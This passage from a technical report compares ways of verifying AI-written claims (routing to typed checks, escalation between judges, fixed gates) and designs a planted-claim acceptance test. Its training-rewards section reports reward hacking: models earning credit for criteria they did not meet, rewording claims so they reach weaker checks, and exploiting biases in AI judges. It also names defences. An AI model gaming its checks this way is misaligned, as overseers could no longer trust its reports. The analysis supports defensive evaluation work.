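With GPT-4o mini, choosing a check helped a lot, and imperfect choices lowered the score by only two to four points. With Llama 3 8B on JudgeBench, always using the right check would have scored 17.6 points above the single scorer, but the system's own choices scored 2.6 points below it. This is the clearest evidence that poor routing can cancel the benefit of good checks. It doesn't show that matching checks to claim types produced the gains by itself, because the specialised checks worked in several steps and the single scorer in one.

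A newer test produced evidence against routing. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) compared four ways of checking 95 claims from eight fields, including history, medicine and mathematics. All four used GPT-5.4. The routed version could search the web, search academic papers or run code, and it could answer "uncertain".

| Method | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
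|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 from memory | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 reasoning step by step | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Web search for every claim | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Choice of tools | 87 | 2 | 6 |

Yang emphasises that the routed version was right on 97.8% of the claims it answered. But it made as many mistakes as plain web search, so leaving six more claims unresolved did not improve its results here. The test was also too easy to show much, since GPT-5.4 got 92 claims right from memory. The routing was not strict either, because the instructions told the agent to start with web search and it based most of its verdicts on web pages.

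Routing should help more when a single checker has different weaknesses on different types of claim. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, found such differences in a small verifier of about a billion parameters. On general claims, its most common mistake was to accept a claim that merely shared words with the document. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from demanding explicit evidence for every detail. On mathematical claims, its verdicts were close to random, and 43% of its errors came from arithmetic. For example, it rejected a correct statement that a woman earns $18 a day, although a calculator could have confirmed it from the figures in the document.

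Large models no longer fail at arithmetic this simple. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, gave 15 language-model judges 108 replies to school-level maths problems, and the only misses were three invalid outputs from one model. But the researchers found a similar divide on harder material when they compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability without an explanation. JEV cost about 1/277 as much and came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when the answer was visible in the text, but it trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

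Li and colleagues then tested escalation. JEV compared two answers, and if its confidence was below 90%, GPT-6 Astra compared them instead. They fixed this threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs. JEV escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of its errors. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

A live test on 570 harder pairs used stricter thresholds, set with 100 labelled examples from each of two sources. JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's 90.2%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to Astra and saved only a quarter of the cost. Both results concern choosing between two answers, which is easier than deciding whether one claim is true.

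This is the strongest evidence for any alternative to routing, but it also shows where escalation fails. When judges had no reference to compare with, JEV agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 agreed 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was 91% and 96%, respectively. A judge that reads F without seeing the queue log is in a similar position, so operators would get little warning from its confidence.

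Escalation also works better when it is adjusted to the type of material. With about 100 labelled examples, Li and colleagues' safest rule had about a 5% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Setting separate thresholds for the easier and harder benchmarks reduced that chance to under 1%. In the live test, JEV's confidence was least informative on formatting requirements, the kind of constraint that Peng and colleagues checked with code. A pipeline could therefore check these claims directly with code and use escalation for the rest.

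Choosing between similar checks seems to achieve little. In *RouteAudit*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 480 routers to decide which of up to three AI verifiers to use on each school maths problem. At the study's main price for a verifier call, none beat the best fixed choice. In three of the four set-ups, a single verifier chosen in advance was as accurate as using all of them. The verifiers often made the same mistakes because they looked at the same answers and two of them shared a model. Even a perfect router would have gained only 1.1 to 1.7 points. The study is a good reason not to count three prompts to the same model as three checks, but it provides little evidence about sending M to Lean and F to a power meter, because those checks fail for different reasons.

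The evidence for a fixed series is the thinnest. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, proposes four gates for AI-written economic theory, ordered from cheapest to costliest:

1. The author model states the claim precisely, shows every step and marks any gaps.
2. A second model tries to refute the claim, and a person decides which objections are sound.
3. A separate program tests anything that it can calculate.
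4. A reviewer approves the claim, approves it with warnings or rejects it.

Koren developed the gates while using AI models to design incentives for honest grading. OpenAI's Codex refuted three claims by Claude Opus 4.8. One was that a grading rule gave students no incentive to manipulate it in any outcome, which was true only on average. Another was that a set of payments would always balance, which was impossible. In a separate run, the reviewer rejected a whole part of the project because its scheme for encouraging honest grades paid more for giving everyone the same grade.

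The gates caught real errors, but the evidence comes from one problem and one operator, and there is no count of false objections or of errors that every gate missed. The third gate also applies only to claims with something to calculate, so even this fixed series sorts claims to some extent. All of Koren's claims were theoretical, so the example supports ordering the checks within a type but doesn't show that one series could replace sorting by type.

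### When verdicts become training rewards

Developers can use a pipeline's verdicts to train the AI system that writes the claims. Any weakness in a check then matters much more, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a flaw only if the system sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. The system doesn't need to plan this, because a mistake that passes by chance becomes slightly more likely the next time.

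In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on medical questions, using a cheap AI verifier to decide which criteria each answer met. Among the criteria for which the model newly gained credit, the share it hadn't actually met rose from about 39% at the start of training to about 64% by the end. On a separate medical benchmark, the model improved for 200 training steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A model trained with a stronger verifier kept improving.

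Typed checks add two problems. First, a system may favour the types of claim that pass most easily. Suppose developers reward each accepted claim. Proving M is hard, and P brings no reward until next month, but "job 5113 started at 10.04" passes a log check almost immediately. Training would then favour reports full of trivial facts.

The second is that a system may word a claim to get a weaker check. "The scheduler will cut waiting by 10%" is a prediction, and the trial can refute it. "Our analysis indicates that the scheduler will cut waiting by 10%" looks like a reported fact about an analysis. A pipeline might accept it after finding the analysis in a log, even if the forecast is poor.

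The earlier illustrative figures show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 point, a rejected claim loses 1, and an omitted claim earns 0. A false claim sent to the right check has an expected score of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. If rewording the claim sends it to the wrong check, its expected score rises to 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20.

Random second checks can reverse this. Suppose the operators randomly select a share *s* of accepted claims for a second check that catches 98% of the false claims the first check missed. A misrouted false claim then survives with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.98*s*). Its expected score is negative if that probability is below one half, which happens when *s* is above about 17%. The operators could also raise the penalty for rejection above 1.5 points, but that would discourage true claims that a check might wrongly reject.

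The second check must use a different method from the first. *CoVeR* (2026) tested whether a low-compute signal could catch a trained verifier's mistakes. The signal failed because both it and the verifier depended on how similar the claim was to the evidence, so misleading text that caused an error in one usually caused an error in the other. For F, a power meter is a much better second check than another model reading the same log.

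Whoever makes a claim also shouldn't choose its label. A separate labeller can rewrite the claim in plain terms before assigning a type, and use both checks when two types seem possible. Peng and colleagues' router chooses checks by reading the instruction and not the response, so the wording of the response can't influence the choice. The operators could similarly choose the questions and their checks before the AI system writes its report, and reward correct answers to those questions instead of the number of accepted claims.

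Developers can look for loopholes before training by measuring how often each check accepts a known trick and how often the untrained system already uses it. They should keep looking during training, since a rare trick may take time to spread. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into AI judges. The systems being trained learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, but not the other two. An AI agent that audited the training without knowledge of the judge flagged all six. At the data centre, a sudden rise in reported facts or in phrases like "our analysis indicates" would be a good reason to investigate.

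### An acceptance test

The published evidence can't show operators which arrangement suits their own claims, but they can test this by planting claims whose truth they already know. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, offers a convenient way to write them. It took correct sequences of actions, made changes known either to keep them valid or to break them, and tested whether its verifier could tell the difference. Such testing matters because, during training, an agent had learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which caused the AI judge to accept wrong results.

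The operators could write pairs such as these:

| Type | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | On identical machines, total running time never exceeds twice the shortest possible | On identical machines, it never exceeds 1.4 times the shortest possible |
| Prediction | An event that happened in an unpublished past trial | An event that didn't happen in that trial |
| Reported fact | The trial list contained 400 machines | The trial ran on 400 machines |
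| Mixed | The nightly run is guaranteed to meet its deadline under the conditions the operators worked out | The run is guaranteed to meet its deadline whenever the backup finishes |

The second mathematical claim is false because the earlier example with two machines reached a ratio of 1.5. Some claims should also be worded misleadingly, such as a mathematical claim written like a measurement. Predictions need two stages. While the operators withhold the outcome, the right verdict is "unresolved" and any acceptance is a mistake. They then release the outcome and ask again. Judgements of value need a separate test of whether independent reviewers agree, because nobody can plant a known answer.

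With 150 true and 150 false claims of each type, the test has 1,200 claims. The operators mix them with real ones, so that reviewers don't know which are planted, and measure:

- **Misrouting:** counted separately for true and false claims.
- **False acceptance and false rejection:** counted separately for each type.
- **Unresolved verdicts:** the share of claims without an answer by the deadline, leaving out predictions whose outcome is still secret.
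- **Delay and cost:** the time from report to verdict, the money spent and the reviewer hours used.

Every arrangement should receive the same claims and the same budget. Hu and colleagues' results suggest adding two arrangements to the comparison. The first uses the best single specialised check for every claim, since a fixed choice can sometimes match a router. The second routes claims using correct labels, which shows how much routing could improve with better labelling.

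The test is large enough to find differences that matter. If routing accepts 5% of false claims of one type and the general judge accepts 15%, then with 150 claims the gap is about three standard errors. If the rates were 5% and 6%, the gap would be too small to detect even with all 600 false claims. Hu and colleagues' procedure, which made many comparisons at once on 1,319 questions, would have detected a true gain of three points only 44% of the time. If the test finds no difference, the operators should report how large a difference it could have missed.

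The operators should decide in advance what would count as failure for routing. They could require it to accept at least five percentage points fewer false claims than the general judge, reject at most two points more true ones, and stay within 40 reviewer hours a week. If routing fails, they can find out why by comparing the version with correct labels to the judge. If even that version does no better, the specialised checks aren't worth the extra work, and better labels won't help. If that version does much better, the labelling is the problem, and the operators should use the judge until they have fixed it.

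Two other results would count against routing even if it met the main target. First, routing might accept fewer false claims only because it leaves more claims unresolved. The operators can test this by letting the general judge leave the same share unresolved, starting with the claims it is least sure about, and comparing again. Second, routing might do well on simple claims but worse than the judge on mixed ones. Since X is probably the claim the operators care about most, this second result could be enough to reject routing for this data centre, or at least to send mixed claims elsewhere.

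The operators should keep the planted claims out of any training data and write new ones for each test. They should repeat the test whenever they replace the general judge. The pipeline has to misroute fewer claims to beat a better judge, so one that passed easily this year could lose to a single model next year even if its own performance hasn't dropped.
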